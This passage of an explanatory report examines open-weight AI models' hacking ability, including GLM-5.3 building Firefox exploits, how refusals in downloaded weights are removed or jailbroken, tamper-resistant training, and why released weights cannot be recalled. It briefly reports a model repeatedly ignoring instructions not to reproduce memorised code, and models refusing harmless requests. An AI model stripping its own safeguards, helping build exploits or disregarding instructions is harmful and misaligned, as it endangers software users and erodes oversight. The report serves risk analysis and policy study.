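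Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous and would spread. A report that they have spread to a badly protected Chinese model therefore supports both its business and its policy. But reporting that a rival's free model nearly equals its own restricted one is not good advertising for Anthropic, and the American and Japanese institutes, which sell no models, also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3. The finding about capability is therefore fairly secure. Anthropic's comparison of the two companies' safeguards calls for more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a more direct interest in the result.

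### Irregular's multi-stage attacks

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks in October 2026, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to other machines inside the network and extracted the target data. It also wrote scripts and repaired them when they broke.

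This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The "at least once" standard is generous because a model that completes a scenario once in many attempts counts the same as one that completes it every time. In a real network, each failed attempt is a chance for someone to notice the attack.

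Another part of Irregular's study casts doubt on some tests of whether models can find software flaws. The researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can help it spot what the testers changed. In some of those runs, it had already found the flaw and used the remembered code to confirm it, so it would not necessarily have failed without that memory. When the researchers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway.

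This memory is much less useful to an attacker, because a real flaw is normally part of the original code and so also appears in the version the model remembers. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds real ones. Closed models also remember code, so comparisons between open and closed models may be less distorted than the scores themselves.

### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

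Epoch AI avoided the problem of memorised answers by using security fixes that were only days or weeks old. The team gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For each Firefox release, the model could use only what was public on the day that version came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it with that version, without the visitor clicking on anything.

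GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. Besides reading files, such an attack could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

In one case, the model identified a memory bug in Firefox from the fix for it, then used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added further stages until loading the page was enough to read the file. This test is much closer to a real attack than an ExploitBench task is, because the model had to choose a promising flaw by itself and get past all of the browser's defences.

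The perfect score includes successes that are not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions needed the same unpublished flaw, combined with a flaw revealed by a fix. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the next attack would probably be harder.

Mythos Preview had a lower success rate than GLM-5.3 on a seemingly similar test, but the two results don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits from eight. They tested it on each fix, while Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on each release. A release can contain many fixes, and an attacker needs only one that reveals an exploitable flaw. Epoch AI also asked for a stolen file, whereas Xiao and colleagues required the exploit to run code.

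GLM-5.3 could not break into Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues do not think this proves that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out days after they published, has since matched Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated attacks.

The attempt probably failed where Anthropic's $20 attack on the same browser succeeded because the tasks were different. Epoch AI needed an attack that worked on the current Chrome release, starting from whatever the latest fixes revealed. ExploitBench gives the model known flaws, so the model doesn't have to search for a usable one, which can be the most expensive part of an attack. If Anthropic's test did the same, the $20 covered only building an attack from known flaws, and nobody has yet shown an open-weight model breaking into an up-to-date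 copy of Chrome.

The model also had an advantage with Firefox because the browser's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix directly. Many companies distribute only the finished program, and an attacker has to work out the fix from that. Mythos Preview can do this. Xiao and colleagues gave it 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and it used eight of them to build exploits that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. Epoch AI did not test whether an open-weight model can do the same.

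### What the test networks leave out

Nobody defends The Last Ones, and its designers made sure that there is a route through it. A model can therefore try one attack after another, without having to avoid detection, until it finds one that works. At a company with a competent security team, defenders might notice the same behaviour and stop the attack within minutes.

This matters more for a model that gets stuck and tries again than for one that goes straight to its target. K3 failed to complete the network in nine of ten attempts. An attacker on a monitored network may not get ten attempts, because the first failure can alert the defenders.

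Some tests cover evasion. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a report on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex, lists benchmarks for avoiding detection among its sets of single tasks. But avoiding detection in one short task is easier than staying hidden throughout an attack with dozens of steps. The UK institute's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro used stronger security measures but still had no human defenders.

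Epoch AI's team also attacked an offline copy of the target and stopped once the web page had read the file, so the study did not cover finding victims or avoiding detection.

Testing without defenders probably makes little difference for the weakest targets. A small firm with outdated software and nobody watching its network at night may be much like the test network The Last Ones. Results from an undefended network are much less informative about a bank with a security team.

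### How much expert work lay behind the results

In each of these tests, the model did its part without step-by-step help, but only after experts had set up the task.

| Test | What experts supplied | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws, V8 on its own, a tool that graded each submission | Wrote the exploit |
| The Last Ones | Access to the network and a route that was certain to work | Found and followed the route |
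| Irregular's scenarios | Simulated networks and a clear objective | Chose a route, carried out the attack, recovered from failures |
| Ament and colleagues | A realistic offline environment and a great deal of preliminary testing | Picked a flaw, built the exploit and got past further protections |

ExploitBench would be the easiest of these for a novice to repeat. The benchmark is public, and running the whole set of tasks on Z.ai's hosted service costs less than a laptop. But the Japanese institute's specialists got almost nothing from GLM-5.3 until they studied its logs and changed the harness. A beginner using the original settings would probably have decided that the model couldn't write exploits. Even a beginner who got it working would only have exploit code for old flaws in a copy of V8 without Chrome's other protections.

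Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding flaws in harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Running a finished harness takes much less skill than building a good one.

Ament and colleagues set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Their $1,000 attacks fit that description, but they spent more than $100,000 on computation for the Firefox work, much of it on building the test environment and on early experiments. An unsophisticated hacker wouldn't have had that money and probably wouldn't have known what to spend it on.

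If S is the cost of preparation, c the cost of each attack and n the number of releases attacked, the average cost per release is

S/n + c

The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of the total, which leaves at least $94,000 for preparation. The average cost per release is nearly $17,000 over six releases, and would fall to roughly $2,900 over 50, about a year's worth now that Firefox comes out weekly. These figures exclude salaries and assume that the preparation doesn't go out of date, but the fix of 27 October closed a flaw that the recent attacks depended on.

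Someone given a copy of the finished setup would pay only the $1,000. So a novice almost certainly couldn't have reproduced the study from scratch, but might be able to run the setup if an expert packaged and maintained it. The novice would then have a web page that steals files from Firefox users, but would still have to get people to visit it before Mozilla's next update.

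## Why safety restrictions do not hold in downloaded weights

An expert who packages an attack setup for other people needs a model that will not refuse requests. The expert can usually get this from a downloaded model, because refusals are part of the weights and anyone who has the weights can change them. Nobody has yet shown how to publish a capable model with restrictions that a determined user cannot remove. Researchers have had some success at keeping dangerous biology knowledge out of small models, but hacking ability is much harder to isolate.

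### Refusal as a learned habit

A model learns to program from trillions of tokens of text and code. Refusal training comes late and is small by comparison. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. It then trained a separate copy to behave well and merged that copy's behaviour into the final model. Safety examples made up only 1.6 percent of the example answers used to train the copy.

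Late training of this kind mostly changes how a model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study in which Jain and colleagues described the usual result of further training as a thin "wrapper" around what the model could already do. A little more training can bring the hidden ability back.

A model's refusals shift even during its developer's own training. Reflection was trying to keep Beam refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. During one stage of training, Beam's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent, while its willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. The next stage, which merged in the model's other skills, reversed more than half of the first change and most of the second.

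Someone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals with little loss of ability. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 as a test. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 percent afterwards. Its results on science questions did not drop. Those questions could miss a small loss in hacking ability, but an attacker could probably tolerate one.

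Often the user only has to ask again. If a model refuses a request with probability r each time, and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed is

1 / (1 − r)

Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 percent of the time, so a user would need about nine attempts on average to get one answered if the attempts were independent. This is only a rough guide, because a model may refuse some requests every time and others hardly ever. A hosted service could ban an account after eight refused requests in a row, but no provider counts refusals when the model runs on a private computer.

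Beam also turns away nearly one in five harmless requests, which gives law-abiding people a reason to want the refusals gone too.

Some protections survive a download because they serve the person running the model. For example, a stranger may hide instructions in an email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The user has good reason to keep that resistance, whereas refusals restrict the user and last only until the user decides to remove them.

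### What open-weight models refused in tests

GLM-5.2 refuses requests that sound criminal but helps with the same work when the request doesn't sound criminal. CAISI gave it 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past common defences, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and used whichever worked best on GLM-5.2. The model still refused most requests, and the answers it did give tended to be less detailed than before.

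CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which involve writing a working exploit but don't mention a crime. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused.

This probably explains why another tester found no refusals. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. That is a good result for Anthropic's safeguards, but they also blocked a legitimate tester and might have done the same to a company checking its own software.

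The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it found "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly ones that involved working out what a compiled program does. When the institute's staff gave it the same task again, it complied after a few attempts.

None of these testers altered the models. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since it tried only different wordings.

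GLM-5.3 was much better at writing exploits, and its safeguards were still weak. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them in most simulated attempts. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried three approaches 50 times each, and they succeeded 64, 92 and 100 percent of the time. The approach with the 64 percent success rate used only wording, which anyone can try on any model. The other two required a degree of control over the model that Claude's customers don't have.

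The fairest comparison between the two companies uses only the 64 percent figure. With 50 attempts, the true rate could be from about 50 to 76 percent. The same wording failed against Claude, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The failure of one wording is also weak evidence that others would fail.

Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3, to finish its safety evaluation and harden the model. Fasano and colleagues write that the model came out "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, because people could remove any safeguards Z.ai added in those two weeks.

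### Jailbreaks of closed models

Safety restrictions also fail in closed models. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new wording for each one. Comparing GLM-5.3 with these two models instead of Claude would have shown a much smaller difference on the day of the test.

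The difference between closed and open models grows after release, because the developer of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 for review. It has also proposed a way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, since some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful answers. Z.ai can train GLM-5.4 to resist a jailbreak that worked on GLM-5.3, but that doesn't change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

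The developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak only after learning of it, and an attacker who has found one has no reason to report it. The attacker also keeps whatever the model wrote before the fix. Hosting still makes misuse riskier and less dependable, which probably matters most against people who want a tool they can rely on for months.

### Training that resists tampering

Because changing a model's weights can remove its refusals, researchers have tried to train models that stay safe when someone changes their weights. They usually measure a defence by how many steps of hostile retraining it withstands. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly.

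Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, works on the activity inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful and harmless examples so that the harmful ones produce scrambled internal activity while the harmless ones are processed as before. A model trained this way tends to become incoherent when it starts a harmful answer, whereas a model with ordinary refusal training would decline. Latent adversarial training can strengthen the effect. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway.

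Both help against clever wording but have done badly against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that people could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. They left one well-known method out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist retraining and made models write less fluently.

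Defences are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, where each team picks its own attacks and its own measure of success, so a team can get a good result by testing its defence only against weak attacks. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. These include retraining for harmless purposes as well as hostile ones, since a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

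Attackers have an advantage because the developer has to publish one set of weights first. Attackers can then try one method after another for removing the restrictions and check each time whether it worked. If an attempt ruins the model, they still have the original download.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Users can't extract information from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by removing material related to biological weapons from training text, then training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained.

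Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list and passed those with fewer than two, which cleared more than 90 percent of the documents with almost no computation. In the second, a small language model classified the remaining documents by whether they were about the dangerous subject or only used some of the same words. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8 percent of documents in the main phase of training.

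The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much retraining as the other defences could withstand.

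This is the best reported result for lasting protection, but the models were small and the attack was modest. Each model was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, while the attack used 300 million. By the usual rule for estimating computation, the attack took about 1/1,800 of the computation used to train the model. A state or a large company could use far more.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the relevant text, for example through a search tool, because the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking helped with that weakness, and the two defences worked better together than separately. But no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

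Large developers have been slow to filter training data for particular dangers. Reflection's report on Beam describes safety filtering that removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but Reflection has left filters for particular dangers to future models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the typical score of expert biologists. GLM-5.2 was nearly level at 60.7 percent. Because Reflection hasn't yet filtered for this kind of knowledge, Beam's score isn't evidence that such filtering fails at full scale.

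### Why hacking is harder to leave out

A developer who wanted to do the same for hacking would first have to decide what to remove. Much of the dangerous biology is in specialist papers, and a model can write emails and programs well without them. But the knowledge behind an exploit is mostly ordinary programming, such as how a program stores data in memory, what happens when it writes past the end of its reserved space, and how to read other people's code and find the mistake. A model that has never learned about that kind of mistake will make it when writing code for customers and miss it when checking code they have written.

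CAISI had to state a criminal purpose in each of its 30 test requests because so many hacking tasks can be legitimate, depending on who asks.

Filtering training data is least effective when the user supplies the missing knowledge, as nearly always happens in an attack on software. The model has access to the target's code, or at least to the running program. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, the model got the locations of the flaws from the published fixes. Filtering could not have kept those fixes from the model, because Mozilla published them after Z.ai had released it.

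Practice can also restore the hacking ability that data filtering removed from a model, because software can grade the model's attempts automatically. Testing a biological method, by contrast, takes a laboratory and a lot of time.

Developers' one remaining choice is whether to train a model on hacking at all. If Z.ai had left the hacking exercises out of GLM-5.3's post-training, the model would probably have been much less dangerous. Somebody else could add such exercises later, but most criminals lack the means. Defensive training is hard to separate from offensive training, though. Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws, a skill defenders want, and it also got better at exploiting them.

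When a request doesn't reveal whether its purpose is criminal, a developer can check who is asking. Anthropic does this with Mythos, which Baptista and Chen describe as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. So closed developers make unrestricted models too, but they guard against misuse by choosing who gets access. Developers can't do this with weights that anyone can download.

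### Testing a misused version before release

A developer that expects users to remove its model's restrictions can find out before release how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Acting as a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking puzzles.

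Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The misused versions were at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models, and only in biology. OpenAI took these results as a reason to go ahead with the release.

This kind of test protects nobody once the model is released, but it does examine the right version of the model. A refusal rate describes the version the developer publishes, and an attacker will use a different one. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included no version with the refusals removed, so even a good government evaluation can leave the worst case unmeasured.

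The answer depends on what the developer compares the model with. Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in four areas, including hacking, meaning that the model adds no material danger beyond comparable open-weight models. By that standard, each release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI's comparison with o3 also used a fixed threshold, which doesn't rise when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

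Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and attackers have longer to try than testers do. Japan's AI Safety Institute first recorded a near-zero ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3. A developer who got that score and stopped testing would have concluded that the model could hardly write an exploit, and would have published the model.

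## Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer may publish a model and only later learn that it is more dangerous than the tests suggested. The developer can then delete its own download page, but not the copies other people have made. Since 2023, Meta, Microsoft and the image-generation company Runway have each withdrawn, or tried to withdraw, a well-known model, and people could still download all three afterwards.

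### From the download page to private machines

A recall would have to reach everyone who has a copy of the file, and no developer has a list of these people. Hosting sites count downloads, but that count can be far from the number of people who have copies. One company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and a copy made from a colleague's hard drive isn't counted.

Some people who download a model upload it again, on the same site or a different one. Anyone recalling the model would have to find each of these public copies, or mirrors, and persuade its host to delete it. A site can find exact copies automatically by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), but only among its own files. A ban on one site may also lead users to move the files to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports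 that after Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face in an organised archiving effort.

File sharing needs no hosting site. With BitTorrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so the file stays available as long as the connected computers hold all the pieces between them. Mistral AI, a French company, released its first model this way in 2023 by posting a magnet link, a line of text that file-sharing software uses to find other people with the file. This is why the headline of 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* calls the model undeletable. As Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* explains, anyone can copy such a link, and there is no file behind it for a website to delete.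 A recall would require every participant to stop sharing, and anyone who had kept the model could start again later. A December 2026 post on a Korean developers' forum describes a members-only file-sharing archive that listed 33 models, 23 of them with their refusals removed, and that gives members extra credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left.

Many people change a model before they share it, by compressing it for cheaper hardware, training it for a particular job or combining it with another model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who do this work. Even a tiny change gives a file a different hash, so a search for exact copies misses it. Anyone attempting a recall would have to recognise the model from its behaviour or from statistical traces in its weights, and decide how much change turns it into a different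 model.

The number of files makes such a search harder. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a security researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories (project pages with their files) on Hugging Face. About 226,000 of them used GGUF, a format common on home computers. Those held 2.56 petabytes in total, an average of roughly 11 gigabytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It is also unclear who would receive recall orders. According to Hugging Face (2026), about half of all downloads on the site are of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country.

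Many copies of the weights end up on people's own computers, where they can run without an internet connection. A recall would require deleting these copies remotely, and there is no way to do that. Even if the developer supplied a program that checked for a recall order at startup, users could run the weights with a different program.

Even if every holder promised to cooperate with a recall, nobody could check that they had deleted anything.

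### The odds of deleting every copy

Suppose N people hold a copy, and each deletes it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

q^N

With 1,000 holders and a 99 percent chance that each one deletes, this is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. For even a 50 percent chance of removing them all, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 99.93 percent.

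The holders' decisions wouldn't be fully independent. A new law or an alarming news story might lead many people to delete the model at once, which would make complete deletion more likely than the formula suggests. But the average number of surviving copies, N × (1 − q), would be the same whether or not the decisions were independent. If 99 percent of holders delete their copies, one percent of the copies remain.

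Treating all holders alike is a bigger mistake. If the decisions are independent but the probabilities differ, the chance of removing every copy is

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N

The chance that every holder deletes the model can't be higher than the chance that the least willing holder does. The people a recall most needs to reach, those who intend to misuse the model, are also the least likely to delete it. If ten of 1,000 holders want it for attacks and each has an independent 10 percent chance of deleting it, the chance of removing every copy is at most one in ten billion, even if the other 990 all comply. Anyone who keeps a copy can upload the model again.

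Some copies survive even when their holders have good reason to delete them. The scan Faisal describes found five repositories whose files contained hidden malicious content, including a program that gave a stranger control of the user's computer. People had downloaded the files 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. A copy of one repository was still available on another site when the article appeared.

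### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. A restricted release like this fails if even one recipient leaks the weights. If Meta had approved 500 people and each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 92 percent.

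Several other torrents soon carried the model, according to CyberScoop, and someone proposed putting a link to it on Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about a project that helped people download LLaMA (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, because users had made hundreds of copies of the project in less than three weeks. Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove a copy of the model. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment.

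The takedown notices removed pages from sites that cooperate with such requests, but the torrents didn't depend on those sites. The notices also relied on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2 but also failed to recall it. Its researchers published the language model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, they apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. The larger of the two published versions has 141 billion parameters, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could have copied it in less than 40 minutes.

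404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people copied WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. By 16 April 2024, one day after the release, another user, xzuyn (2024), in *Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*, was replacing the links in one copy's description with links to archived versions of Microsoft's pages. That copy, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026, and its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

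Microsoft also had a weaker legal position than Meta because it had published the larger version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the work. WizardLM's announcement, *Introducing WizardLM-2!*, also promised a third version with 70 billion parameters "in the coming days". Microsoft could still withhold that version's weights because they were not yet public, which is the advantage of delaying a release.

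The third case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Stanford researchers had found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material in its training data, and offenders were using such models to produce more. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), and called this a planned retirement of research models that nobody was maintaining.

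*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) is an account by campaigners who had been pressing hosting sites about an image model and counted its removal from Hugging Face as a victory. But people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month. A day after finding the page gone, the campaigners reported that Civitai still offered the model, along with hundreds of versions derived from it. Civitai told them it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

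Copies also reappeared on Hugging Face. One archival re-upload has the same hash as the deleted original, so the two files are identical. Another mirror was still online in August 2026. A host may not know who is entitled to withdraw a model. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI, which had paid for the computing to train Stable Diffusion, had earlier asked for Runway's original page to be taken down as a leak of its property. Stability AI later dropped the request.

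### Removals by hosting sites

Hosting sites can remove a model without the developer's permission, and Hugging Face sometimes removes unrestricted ones. In early October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that the same uploader still had other models there labelled as unrestricted. One of them, also an altered GLM-5.3, refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders also offered models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

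The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. People disagree about whether this covers a model that has only had its refusals removed, because the person who removed them may have had another purpose. An uploader can also easily get around a rule based on purpose by changing the model's description without changing the file.

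Unrestricted models have become much more common on Hugging Face. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public radio report, counted more than 6,000 in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's July figure of more than 6,500 included more kinds of label, so the difference doesn't measure growth since May. Even 6,500 is only about 0.2 percent of the repositories in the November scan. Hugging Face could easily delete everything with these labels, but uploaders could easily avoid that by no longer using them.

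Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's restrictions themselves, but he worries that a large public site offers the result to everybody. Some users are security professionals investigating flaws, and Woodward considers the models effective for that work. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits make up for the risk. Andrew Arditi, who did early research on how refusals work inside a model, wants a compromise that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard. That would help with future releases, but anyone who already has an unrestricted model can keep using it.

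### The closed models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July. The government had to deal with only one company because customers had never held the weights, so they had no copy to run once Anthropic cut off access. They could keep whatever the models had already written for them, including any working exploits, but couldn't ask for more.

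Because of the withdrawal, customers with no part in the dispute also lost a tool for 19 days. Hugging Face had a similar problem when AI agents broke into its systems in July. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards rejected the evidence because it was full of malicious code. The team instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2, which no outside company could stop it from using or withdraw during the emergency.

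The June order may also have made open weights slightly harder to control. AI-Radar, a technology site, links the order to worries about relying on a single download site, and reports that one group has built a network that passes weights directly between users' computers.

### What can still be limited

Removing a model's best-known page makes the model less convenient to get. In July 2025, a user called aki0327 found that the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was gone and asked for help on Hugging Face's forum. Another user replied with the location of an identical copy. Some people in the same position would have given up, though, and inconvenience did reduce attacks for a while in 2016, when Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised. But according to WYSU, the developer of a popular tool for removing restrictions is already working to keep the tool available if the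 large sites ban the models it produces.

Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can stop offering a particular model. This matters most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run privately. But each host decides for itself. OctoAI put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as Microsoft announced it, and was still inviting people to try it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed the model under a different name, so a search for "WizardLM-2" might have missed it.

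Companies that rent out data-centre hardware can also turn customers away. The weights still exist, but they are of little use to a group that can't get the hardware to run a large model. Refusing customers doesn't restrict models that run on home machines, such as GLM-5.3 Flash.

Models lose their appeal slowly as they age. The person who archived Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes it as several major generations behind, yet it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face almost two years after its release. Developers also stop supporting old models without removing them. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x22B* page marks that model, which Microsoft used to build WizardLM-2, as retired since March 2025 but still lists its weights for download.

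A hacking model keeps its ability as it ages, but the old exploits it was trained on lose value as people install fixes, and newer models make it less appealing. Even a perfect recall of GLM-5.2 in the autumn of 2026 would have achieved little, because attackers could have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which had both overtaken it by then.

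## Whether access turns unskilled people into attackers

Anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, but most people who do will never attack anybody, and those who try may fail. In controlled trials, people with AI models got further in attack exercises than people without them. But beginners on criminal forums had gained little from the same technology up to July 2026. A few criminals with modest skills have done serious damage with AI help, mostly using closed models. There is no good public evidence yet that open-weight models have increased total harm.

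### What to compare a model with

Uplift depends on what the person could have used instead:

uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative

A beginner without any model still has search engines, exploit libraries such as Metasploit and rented attack services. An open-weight model adds the least for a beginner who can already use a closed chatbot. If the chatbot would have written the same script, the open-weight model adds only privacy and freedom from bans.

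Developers' safety policies are vague about how to compare models with existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker. The review criticizes the policy for not quantifying "material". It is also unclear whether a competitor's chatbot counts as a publicly available tool. And a model could turn complete beginners into mediocre attackers without crossing that threshold.

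Uplift also covers only what one person can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the change in the number of attacks separately:

volume uplift = (attempts × attackers, with AI) / (attempts × attackers, without AI)

Here "attempts" means attempts per attacker, so if AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each one made, there would be six times as many attacks. The paper estimates the largest increases for phishing and data theft by attackers at the two lowest skill levels, and a decrease for the most capable spies. These figures come from a risk model, not counts of real attacks.

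Harm depends on two more things:

harm = attackers × attempts × success rate × average damage

With six times as many attacks, total harm would stay the same if the success rate halved and the average damage fell to a third. That could happen if the newcomers were clumsy and mostly picked small targets.

### Trials with people

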